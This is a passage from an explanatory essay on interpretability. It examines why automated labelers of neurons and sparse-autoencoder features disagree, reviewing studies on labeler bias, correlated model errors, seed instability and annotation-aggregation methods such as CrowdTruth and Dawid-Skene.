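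Tigges and colleagues also point out that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as one concept. Grouping by role avoids some of that problem, because two kinds of text can belong together if the network processes them in the same way. Their count of modes and PRISM's comparison of labels could therefore give different answers for the same neuron without either being wrong.

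Their labels predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random. DeepTech reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay, with 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used existing labels to write new texts that should activate each neuron, along with texts of similar meaning that should not. Among the labels the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. These results show that the labels describe real behavior, but they don't rule out a second meaning, because nobody wrote texts to look for one.

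The choice of texts could matter for the same reason. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which documents Goodfire used, and suggests repeating the work on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and prompts with newly invented patterns. A neuron with one function in ordinary text might have a different one in texts like these.

Some of the apparent clarity may also come from the type of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that neurons in such groups respond to unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sends them. For two other models of this type, inneratom-ai also grouped the tokens by k-means, ignoring the router's choices. Neurons appeared nearly as selective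 within these groups, which suggests that much of the selectivity comes from grouping similar tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, and the 90% estimate comes from Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has announced a direct test of that estimate, but it had not appeared by the end of November.

Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels, considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to an October 2026 Newsroom America article on the debate. His criticism applies best to the essay's general theory of how networks learn. The measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap are more specific, and they point in the same direction.

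If they are right, disagreement between labelers is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it once seemed, because fewer neurons have unrelated meanings. Suppose two labelers disagree on 80% of polysemantic features and 40% of all others. These rates are invented, since no study has measured them. If half of the features are polysemantic, a disagreement indicates a polysemantic feature 67% of the time. If only 5% are, it does so about 10% of the time. The late-2026 results suggest that the polysemantic share is closer to 5% than to half for strong activations of neurons in recent models, but they provide no comparable count for SAE features such as 62551.

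## Does disagreement reveal the bias of a labeler?

If few neurons have unrelated meanings, most disagreements about neurons must have another cause. One candidate is labeler bias, an error that the same labeler makes across features. A chance error tends to disappear when the same labeler runs again, and a difficulty in the feature itself remains when a different labeler is used. A bias reappears when the same labeler labels other features, so nobody can identify one from a single pair of labels, such as those for feature 62551.

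### Comparing vocabularies, then testing the labels

Researchers can look for a bias by comparing the kinds of words that two labelers use across many features. Suppose someone judges which of the two labels is broader for each of 40 features. If neither labeler tended to use broader labels, each would give the broader one for about 20 features. The probability that a given labeler would do so for 30 or more features by chance is about 0.1%.

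A pattern like this shows a habit, which may or may not be an error. The next step is to test the labels on held-out inputs. In the examples from Dalal and colleagues, Concept Induction named objects ("night table", "slope", "road") where GPT-4 named scenes ("bedroom", "outdoor scenery", "urban street scene"). The study's design helps explain this, because Dalal and colleagues linked each image to their concept hierarchy only through its objects, not its scene. But all six labels passed the study's test on matching images, so the habit did little harm. CLIP-Dissect did much worse on the same neurons, which mostly activated less on images matching its labels than on other images. GPT-4 labeled most of these neurons adequately, so the neurons alone cannot explain CLIP-Dissect's failures.

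Some biases of embedding-based labelers come from the embeddings. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect works well only on concepts and images that CLIP handles well, and that it may fail on specialized material such as astronomical images. Dalal and colleagues add that it can return "zebra" when the right answer is stripes. Averaging embeddings also keeps whatever the images share, such as the cats in the carton example. Text embeddings mostly capture topic, which may be why embedding scores matched human scores less well than a language model's scores did.

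When two labelers differ, the established one may be wrong. Li and colleagues examined cases in which a language model judge marked their trained labeler's answer wrong because it did not match Neuronpedia's label. They attributed 43.5% of these apparent errors to poor Neuronpedia labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that activate too rarely to describe well. Only about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the new labeler. They were assessing their own system, but the result shows why distance from a reference label is a poor measure of bias.

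### Why labels come out too broad

The best-documented bias of language-model labelers is that their labels are too broad. The usual prompt contains only activating examples. If all ten passages contain "can't", the labels "can't", "negative contractions" and "informal English" may fit them equally well, and no example rules out the broader two. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the original simulation score depends disproportionately on recall, so scoring may not correct the error.

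Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a labeler that tests its proposals before settling on one:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten strongest examples and proposes four labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the actual activation.
3. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or keeps it and tries a different text.
4. When it has decided on every proposal or run out of turns, it combines the accepted labels into a final description.

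One feature in the language model Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia-style label about contractions with "n't". Test sentences containing "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". Other cases suggest a related bias, in which the labeler tends to name a meaning when the feature responds to particular letters. A label about land-based habitats, animals and planets became one about the word "terrestrial" and its fragments, and a label about Java exceptions became one about the string "IllegalArgument".

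Han and colleagues tested ten features from each of four layers in three models, 120 in all. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from a label that raise the feature to at least half of its highest activation in the ten examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 for the baseline and 0.59 for SAGE. The simulation score differed less, at 0.64 for the baseline and 0.71 for SAGE. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same source of examples, so the difference probably comes from the procedure rather than the language model.

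SAGE's larger gain is on the test that most resembles its own procedure, in which GPT-5 also writes texts and checks whether they activate the feature. Such a test also favors labels that are too narrow. The simulation score better measures how accurately the labels describe existing text, and it improved modestly.

*SAEExplainer*, which narrowed "web development" to Dart code, builds the feedback into training instead. A language model first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels from the feature's direction in the model's internal state. It then generates several labels for each new feature, and a second model writes texts to match them. The label whose texts activate the feature most becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible label with a lower score becomes the rejected one. The language model trains on these pairs, then generates new labels to form pairs for a second round of training.

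The table averages generative accuracy over the six layers in that study, two from each of three models.

| Labeler | Average generative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's labels written by GPT-5 | 41% |
| Neuronpedia's labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | 49% |

A stronger language model on the same platform also produced most of the gain over the default labels. The default labels therefore seem to be broad partly because the labeler was weak, and not only because it lacked feedback.

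The same study looked for repeated vocabulary, a sign of bias that does not depend on activations. Among 2,000 features from one layer, it measured how often features with very different directions received similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. McCann studied a related problem, many features sharing one label, but this rate also counts labels that are similar without being identical.

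Training on activation may create the opposite bias, because a label can earn this reward by describing only the feature's most extreme cases. One feature's label changed from naval ships and their specifications to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and its generative accuracy rose from zero to a perfect score. The complete Dart label mentions a specific library, a specific file and a class called "Zone". A text written from that label produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records.

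Each of these papers evaluates its own method, and neither compares the two methods. The papers are also not fully independent, since *SAEExplainer* takes its generative accuracy test from SAGE and Mengnan Du is an author of both.

### The same sentence in another script

A label can also be too broad in a way that no English test would reveal. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features labeled for a topic still activate when the topic appears in another language or script. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing the words.

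Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added reworded versions that native speakers checked. The main experiments used SAEs with 16,384 features per layer from Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active at each sentence's last token. The overlap between two texts is the intersection over union of their active features. The averages over all layers were:

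- 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in the two scripts
- 0.63 for an English sentence and its rewording
- 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic
- 0.39 for an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, compared with 0.13 for an unrelated Russian sentence

Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the language, script and wording change. Karne then selected features that had a Neuronpedia label about content and were active on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian version. The table shows how often these features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence.

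| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed on Serbian about four times as often, on average, as on reworded English, and 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin script. Karne suggests that the features work best on forms of text common in training, since Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public crawl and Cyrillic is probably the rarer of its two scripts. The features still largely followed content. At the same layer, they activated on 65% of the Cyrillic versions but only about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences.

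The comparison between languages probably overstates the gap, as Karne acknowledges, because the selection required features to be active in English and Russian. Word order also affects which word comes last, so a feature that was active earlier in a translation would count as a failure. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because the wording is identical and treated the same way in both.

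Two labelers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, gave similar Cyrillic-to-Latin ratios at layer 53 (1.35 and 1.36). Karne concludes that the failure lies in the features rather than in either labeler. The ratios are weak evidence for this, because the calculation uses a label only to decide whether to include the feature. The failure rate then depends only on activations, so two labelers that select many of the same features will produce similar rates even if their labels differ.

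Karne manually examined 60 failures and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences on which the feature had failed. For example, one feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In cases like this, the label leaves out part of what activates the feature, even in English.

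Comparing the two labelers would not have exposed these limits. Both gave the label "diseases and conditions" to a feature that did not activate on the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases. For another feature, one gave "mice" and the other "animals in studies". These two labels differ in breadth but share the error of not indicating that the feature can fail to activate on the same content in Cyrillic.

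### How labelers come to share a mistake

Two labelers given the same examples have the same gaps in their evidence. If the strongest examples are all in English, neither labeler has any evidence about the feature's behavior on Serbian text. Using a different language model for each labeler cannot supply that evidence.

Shared prompts have a similar effect. An instruction to write one short phrase can lead both labelers to leave out the same second meaning. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and can come out too general or too specific. Two labelers may therefore agree on a level of detail because they share a prompt.

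Shared training data is harder to avoid. Two models trained on much of the same text may have the same associations, so a few passages about locks and threads could suggest the same programming topic to both, even if the feature responds to something else.

Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence of shared omissions. They collected labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did not all receive the same examples. Three experts then looked for patterns visible in a feature's examples but missing from all three labels. Among the features they judged by hand, they found such a pattern in 5 of 88, 9 of 85 and 6 of 106. Thirteen of these 20 judgments concerned surface patterns such as word fragments, and seven concerned context. These results do not show how common shared omissions are, because the counts are small and the system tended to select ambiguous features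 for inspection.

### A small calculation

Suppose that each of two labelers mislabels 20% of features, and that whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong label. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both are wrong:

F = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two labelers' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 0.2, F is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The share of features that both labelers get right is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + F.

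| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Both right | Labelers agree | Wrong labels among agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 64% | 68% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 70.4% | 80.8% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

A single label has a 20% chance of being wrong. If a second labeler agrees with it, that chance falls to 6% when the labelers' errors are independent, but only to 13% when the errors have a correlation of 0.4. As the correlation rises, the labelers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is correct. These figures assume that two wrong labels are always identical, which understates the difference between the two cases. Independent errors would rarely match, so agreement between labelers with independent errors would be even more reliable.

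The table also shows disagreement falling from 32% of features to 6.4% as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8, although neither labeler has improved. Comparing two labelers can therefore reveal a bias that only one of them has, but a bias they share reduces disagreement and makes them look more reliable.

### Correlated errors among language models

No study appears to have measured the correlation between labelers' errors on features, but several have measured it for language models on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Errors were more similar between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. *Great Models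 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing two weak labelers with two strong ones could therefore reduce their errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement.

That paper also found that language models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues used Llama as both a labeler and the scorer. They acknowledge the risk of such favoritism but argue that yes-or-no tests reduce it.

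Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. If the average correlation between the models' errors is φ, then k models are worth

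n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.18. Adding models cannot raise n above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 (90.9%) and wrong on 29. Some of those 29 items may have been ambiguous, since people also disagreed about many of them, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

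Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false statements, and trained simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models also mattered, and a model from a different family is not necessarily more accurate.

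They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. This check cannot catch models that accept only the false statement, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

Agreement among labelers can also influence the people who check labels. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the labelers' common phrases before looking at the examples. The labelers had agreed on "missing" for one feature, so this expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate. The expert later looked again, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert reversed two other judgments in this way. The two experts who formed their own view of the examples first did not show this effect.

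## Does disagreement reveal a poorly defined feature?

Even two unbiased labelers could disagree about a feature that has no clear meaning, and their disagreement would be a useful warning against trusting any of its labels. But a feature can seem poorly defined because it has no stable pattern, because its pattern does not fit into a short phrase, or because its meaning lies in its effect on the output. Labelers may disagree in all three cases, but only in the first is there nothing to name.

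### Three reasons why a label can fail

If a feature has no stable pattern, each labeler describes whatever its own examples happen to share. The labels should then change between repeated runs of one labeler as well as between labelers. Such features seem to be a minority, at least in the small model that Paulo and Belrose studied, where people did poorly on the intruder test for only about one feature in seven.

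A person may also recognize a feature's pattern without being able to describe it briefly. Cammarata's neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could be an example, because a short label would cover only part of that chain and two labelers could easily report different parts.

It is hard to tell how common this is. People's intruder scores correlate only moderately with detection scores, which could mean that many labels miss a recognizable pattern. But they correlate more closely with fuzzing scores, which also depend on labels, so much of the gap seems to come from the detection test's lack of markers rather than from patterns that words cannot express.

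The "reputation" feature found by Paulo and colleagues shows how a feature can have a clear meaning that a description of its inputs misses. It is feature 157 of 131,000 in an SAE for layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. When it is active, the model tends to write words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, which could be in texts about companies, politicians or restaurants. Its detection score is 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

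Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, one that causes an easily described property of the model's output. A labeler can describe its effect just by noticing what the words have in common, but describing it from its inputs would require approximating everything the model computes up to layer 32 to decide that "reputation" is a likely next word. Two input-based labelers might well disagree about this feature, and a researcher would be wrong to conclude from their disagreement that it is meaningless.

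### Features that depend on the random starting weights

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a feature does not reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE with another seed, its label may describe a product of one training run rather than a unit that the model itself uses. The feature may still have a stable pattern, activating on the same kind of text every time within its own SAE.

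Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often features reappear. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. They did this once with the weights that detect each feature and once with the weights that write it back into the model's internal state. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity above 0.7 each time.

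Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine versions of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the features in any one version had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

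Features without a counterpart in another SAE can still have good labels. One such feature had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for its contrast. On average, features found with more seeds had higher label scores, but a significant share of features found with only one seed also scored well. A missing counterpart is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no describable pattern.

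### Ninety-six runs of the same autoencoder

Two or three runs can show that a feature failed to reappear, but not how likely it is to do so. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. All of them saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. For each feature i in one SAE, they estimated the probability of reappearing as

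p_i = X_i / 95

where X_i is the number of other SAEs that contain at least one feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that of feature i. The directions are the ones that the features add to the model's internal state. Several features may match the same counterpart, but a stricter one-to-one rule gave almost the same matches. The threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

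The average probability was about 0.75. This does not contradict the 30% for Llama, because the models, layers and matching rules all differ. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 of 95) and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% (4 of 95). In their two tables for this setting, 45% and 52% of features were stable, and 8% and 10% were unstable. So between 38% and 47% of the features were in neither group, and the comparisons below leave most of them out.

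To find out whether unstable features matter to the model, the researchers removed some features from the SAE and measured how much less accurately it rebuilt GPT-2's internal state, and how GPT-2's ability to predict the next token changed when the rebuilt state replaced the original. They removed stable features in one condition and four times as many unstable features in the other, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). The unstable group therefore had about 1.6 times as many activations, but removing it did much less damage on both measures.

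Unstable features don't seem to be mostly noise, because their directions lie in a more limited part of GPT-2's internal space than those of stable features. That part is also largely the same in every run. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as for its own.

A small example shows how the space can reappear when no feature does. Suppose that one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along

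(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

The two sets each consist of three perpendicular directions, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 2/3, just below the threshold. Under the matching rule, no feature appears in both sets, even though the two SAEs use different directions to span the same space.

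Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional space. SAEs trained on the data found the other 80 almost every time, while those 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. This shows that a shared space is enough to produce unstable features, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

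Two labelers could therefore agree on an accurate name for an unstable feature even if that feature divides the space arbitrarily. Another training run might divide the same space into features that need other names. More training doesn't fully solve the problem, because about 8% of the features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features ranges from 0.5% in one Gemma 2 SAE to 47% in one Pythia SAE.

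Matching by direction seems to identify features that behave alike. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared activations of matched features from Pythia-70M and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Six simple statistics from a single SAE can also predict which features are stable, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Features with many close neighbors in the same SAE were the most likely to reappear, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

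### Predicting stability from the label

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen3-32B, label the features. Its labels for unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of words, while its labels for stable features more often concerned phrases or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

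They then tested whether GPT-5 could tell which group a feature belongs to from its label alone. GPT-5 first read 50 labels from each group, each marked 0 or 1 by group, without being told what the numbers meant. It then sorted 100 new labels, again 50 from each group, and got 88 right. With a test of this size, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%.

The result shows that the content of a label carries information about stability. It does not show whether disagreement does, because each feature had only one label. Nor does a label about spelling prove that a feature is unstable, because stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one in the SAE itself. If GPT-5 were right 88% of the time for each group, only about 58% of the features it called unstable would be unstable, even without counting the many features in between.

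Unstable features may be indirectly connected with disagreement. Labelers sometimes report a meaning when a feature responds to particular letters, as in Han and colleagues' "terrestrial" example. If unstable features respond to letters more often than stable ones, labelers could disagree about them more often, with one naming the letters and another naming a topic. Nobody appears to have tested this.

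### Do features that reappear keep their labels?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, directly compared labels across training runs. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M and paired the features of two runs one to one. They measured consistency as the average cosine similarity of the pairs, ignoring sign. This average reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the highest activations. It does not mean that 80% of the features reappeared.

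Features that activated more often were more consistent. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent. A labeler then named both features in each sampled pair, and a language model rated the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10.

| Cosine similarity of the paired features | Average similarity of their labels | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 34 |
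| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 311 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 975 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 1,423 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 13,640 |

Closely matched features usually received similar labels, so a label can persist through retraining when its feature does. The averages are rough because each comes from only 20 pairs, and the last group contains 83% of all pairs and a wide range of similarities. The comparison also applies one labeling procedure to two features from different SAEs, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between two procedures labeling the same feature. The labels in the upper rows have low similarity, as one would expect of accurate labels for features that have little to do with each other.

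The studies conflict on which types of SAE are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the best, but Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than an older type that penalizes total activation, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues chose the settings that made each type most consistent, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a feature is stable from its SAE type alone.

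Inconsistency also doesn't show that the features are wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, an SAE had 160 features for 80 true ones. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because the SAE had spare features, each run could learn a different but valid set.

### Good labels for untrained networks

A feature can have a convincing label even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels. In many settings, especially with larger models, the fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell to about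 chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred.

One explanation, suggested by that control, is that a random network still turns the same word into similar internal states, which an SAE can detect. Most features from random networks activated on one or a few words, while features from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The table shows four features from random networks, with shortened labels.

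| Word or word part in the strongest examples | Label |
|---|---|
| "papers" | The word "papers", for written documents |
| "small" | Adjectives of size, or the things they describe |
| "trainers" | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
| "Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |

The label for "papers" is accurate, and two labelers would probably agree on it. Their agreement would show that the feature has a recognizable pattern in text, but not that the network learned the pattern or uses it. Heap and colleagues did not measure agreement because they used only one labeler.

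The label for the "Stark" feature is wrong. The feature's strongest examples mention Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the fictional Tony Stark. Another labeler might have named the word, and the two labelers would then disagree because the first one made a mistake, even though the feature's strongest examples follow a very simple rule.

These results mean that label scores are weak evidence of what a model has learned, though SAEs may still find something meaningful in trained models, as Heap and colleagues note. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar result with a different method. SAEs with directions or activation patterns restricted to random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

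Retraining with other seeds can show that a feature is unstable even when its label scores well. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, although many labels still had high detection scores.

### Instability, missing labels and disagreement

No study has shown that instability across runs, the lack of a good label, and disagreement between labelers occur in the same features. The best evidence is that stable features tend to have better labels. In GPT-2, the share with a perfect detection score was about 4.5 times as high among stable features as among unstable ones. But the Supreme Court feature and the features from random networks are clear exceptions.

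Evidence on whether disagreement reveals a poorly defined feature is missing. Kim and colleagues looked for features without a pattern only among those on which labelers agreed little, so their results cannot show how common such features are where labelers agree. None of the seed studies gave the same feature to two different labelers and compared their disagreement with the feature's stability. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches features of an image model by their effects, but leaves open whether a feature keeps its label in another run.

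The missing link cannot be inferred from the others. Suppose that instability had a correlation of 0.5 with poor labels, and poor labels had a correlation of 0.5 with disagreement. The correlation between instability and disagreement could then be anything from

0.5 × 0.5 − √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)] = −0.5

to 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Unstable features could even cause less disagreement than stable ones, for example if their spelling patterns were easier to name.

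The LessWrong post studied feature 62551 in a single SAE, so it does not show whether the feature would reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. Lim and colleagues' method might estimate this without retraining, but they tested it only on TopK SAEs, whereas the Gemma SAE uses activation thresholds.

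## How can the causes of a disagreement be told apart?

Researchers who collect labels from people faced this problem long before automatic feature labeling existed. If annotators disagree about a sentence, the sentence may be ambiguous, an annotator may be careless, or the categories may overlap. Two methods from research on human annotation help separate these causes, but both rely on assumptions that automatic labelers often violate.

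### Disagreement as information about sentences, workers and categories

Annotation projects have usually treated agreement as a measure of quality and disagreement as error, a habit that Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) criticize in research published between 2020 and 2025. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued instead that disagreement is "not noise but signal". In their method, CrowdTruth, several workers, often 10 to 15, read each sentence and choose which medical relations it expresses between two highlighted terms.

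All the workers chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split between "treats" and "prevents" on a sentence about using DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce, because the sentence was vague. On a sentence about a contrast agent and a disease seen in patients who receive it, some chose "cause" and others "side effect". Even experts could not tell which of these two relations a sentence expressed, so this disagreement came from the categories.

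CrowdTruth scores each of the three possible sources. A sentence's clarity is

clarity = max(n) / √(Σn²)

where n is the number of workers who chose each relation. If all 13 workers choose "symptom", clarity is 1. If their choices are spread over five options with counts of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, it is 4/√34, or about 0.69 (the article gives 0.61 for this sentence). A worker's score depends on similarity to the other workers, calculated after removing the least clear sentences so that nobody loses credit for a difficult batch. A relation's score depends on how often workers who choose it also choose another one.

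*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) makes the three scores depend on each other. Every score starts at 1, and the method recalculates each one, weighted by the others, until they stop changing. Disagreement caused by a poor worker then counts less against the sentence, and disagreement caused by an unclear sentence less against the worker.

In feature labeling, features replace sentences and labelers replace workers. But the category scores need a fixed list of answers, and Dumitrache and colleagues set them all to 1 for open-ended answers, so the method cannot trace disagreement among free-text labels to the vocabulary. It also cannot tell a good labeler from a bad one if there are only two, because each is compared only with the other and both get the same score. In a larger panel, a labeler that is right when the majority shares a mistake gets a low score.

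Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving quality. Giving two labelers the same restrictive prompt could have a similar effect.

### Estimating each labeler's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records in which observers disagree and nobody knows the true answer. Their model assigns each observer a table of error rates and estimates those rates and the true answers together. It alternates between two calculations. Given the current error rates, the probability that an item's true category is k is proportional to

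π_k × h₁(z₁ | k) × h₂(z₂ | k) × …

where π_k is how common the category is, and h₁(z₁ | k) is the probability that observer 1 gives the answer z₁ when the truth is k. The model then re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both calculations until the results settle.

Suppose three labelers sort features into "topic" and "word form", which are equally common. Two labelers are right 80% of the time and say "topic", and one is right 60% of the time and says "word form". The probability of "topic" is

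(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.91

Multiplying the terms is valid only if the labelers' errors are independent once the true category is known. If one of the labelers that output "topic" always copies the other, their labels count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73.

Labelers that share examples or a language model are closer to copying each other than the statistical model allows. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading language models from different providers were each 91 to 93% accurate as judges, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Gorbett and colleagues point out that methods that estimate error rates from agreement fail when errors are correlated like this. In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between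 the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Other assumptions also fail:

- The model expects one true category per item, which a polysemantic feature does not have.
- It assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that an annotator's behavior is constant and depends on an item only through its true category. A labeler may do much worse on features that are hard to describe. An extension called GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adds a difficulty value for each item, but this does not correct for shared mistakes.
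- Two labelers do not supply enough information. With two categories, their answers form a table with three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns (how common one category is, and two error rates for each labeler).

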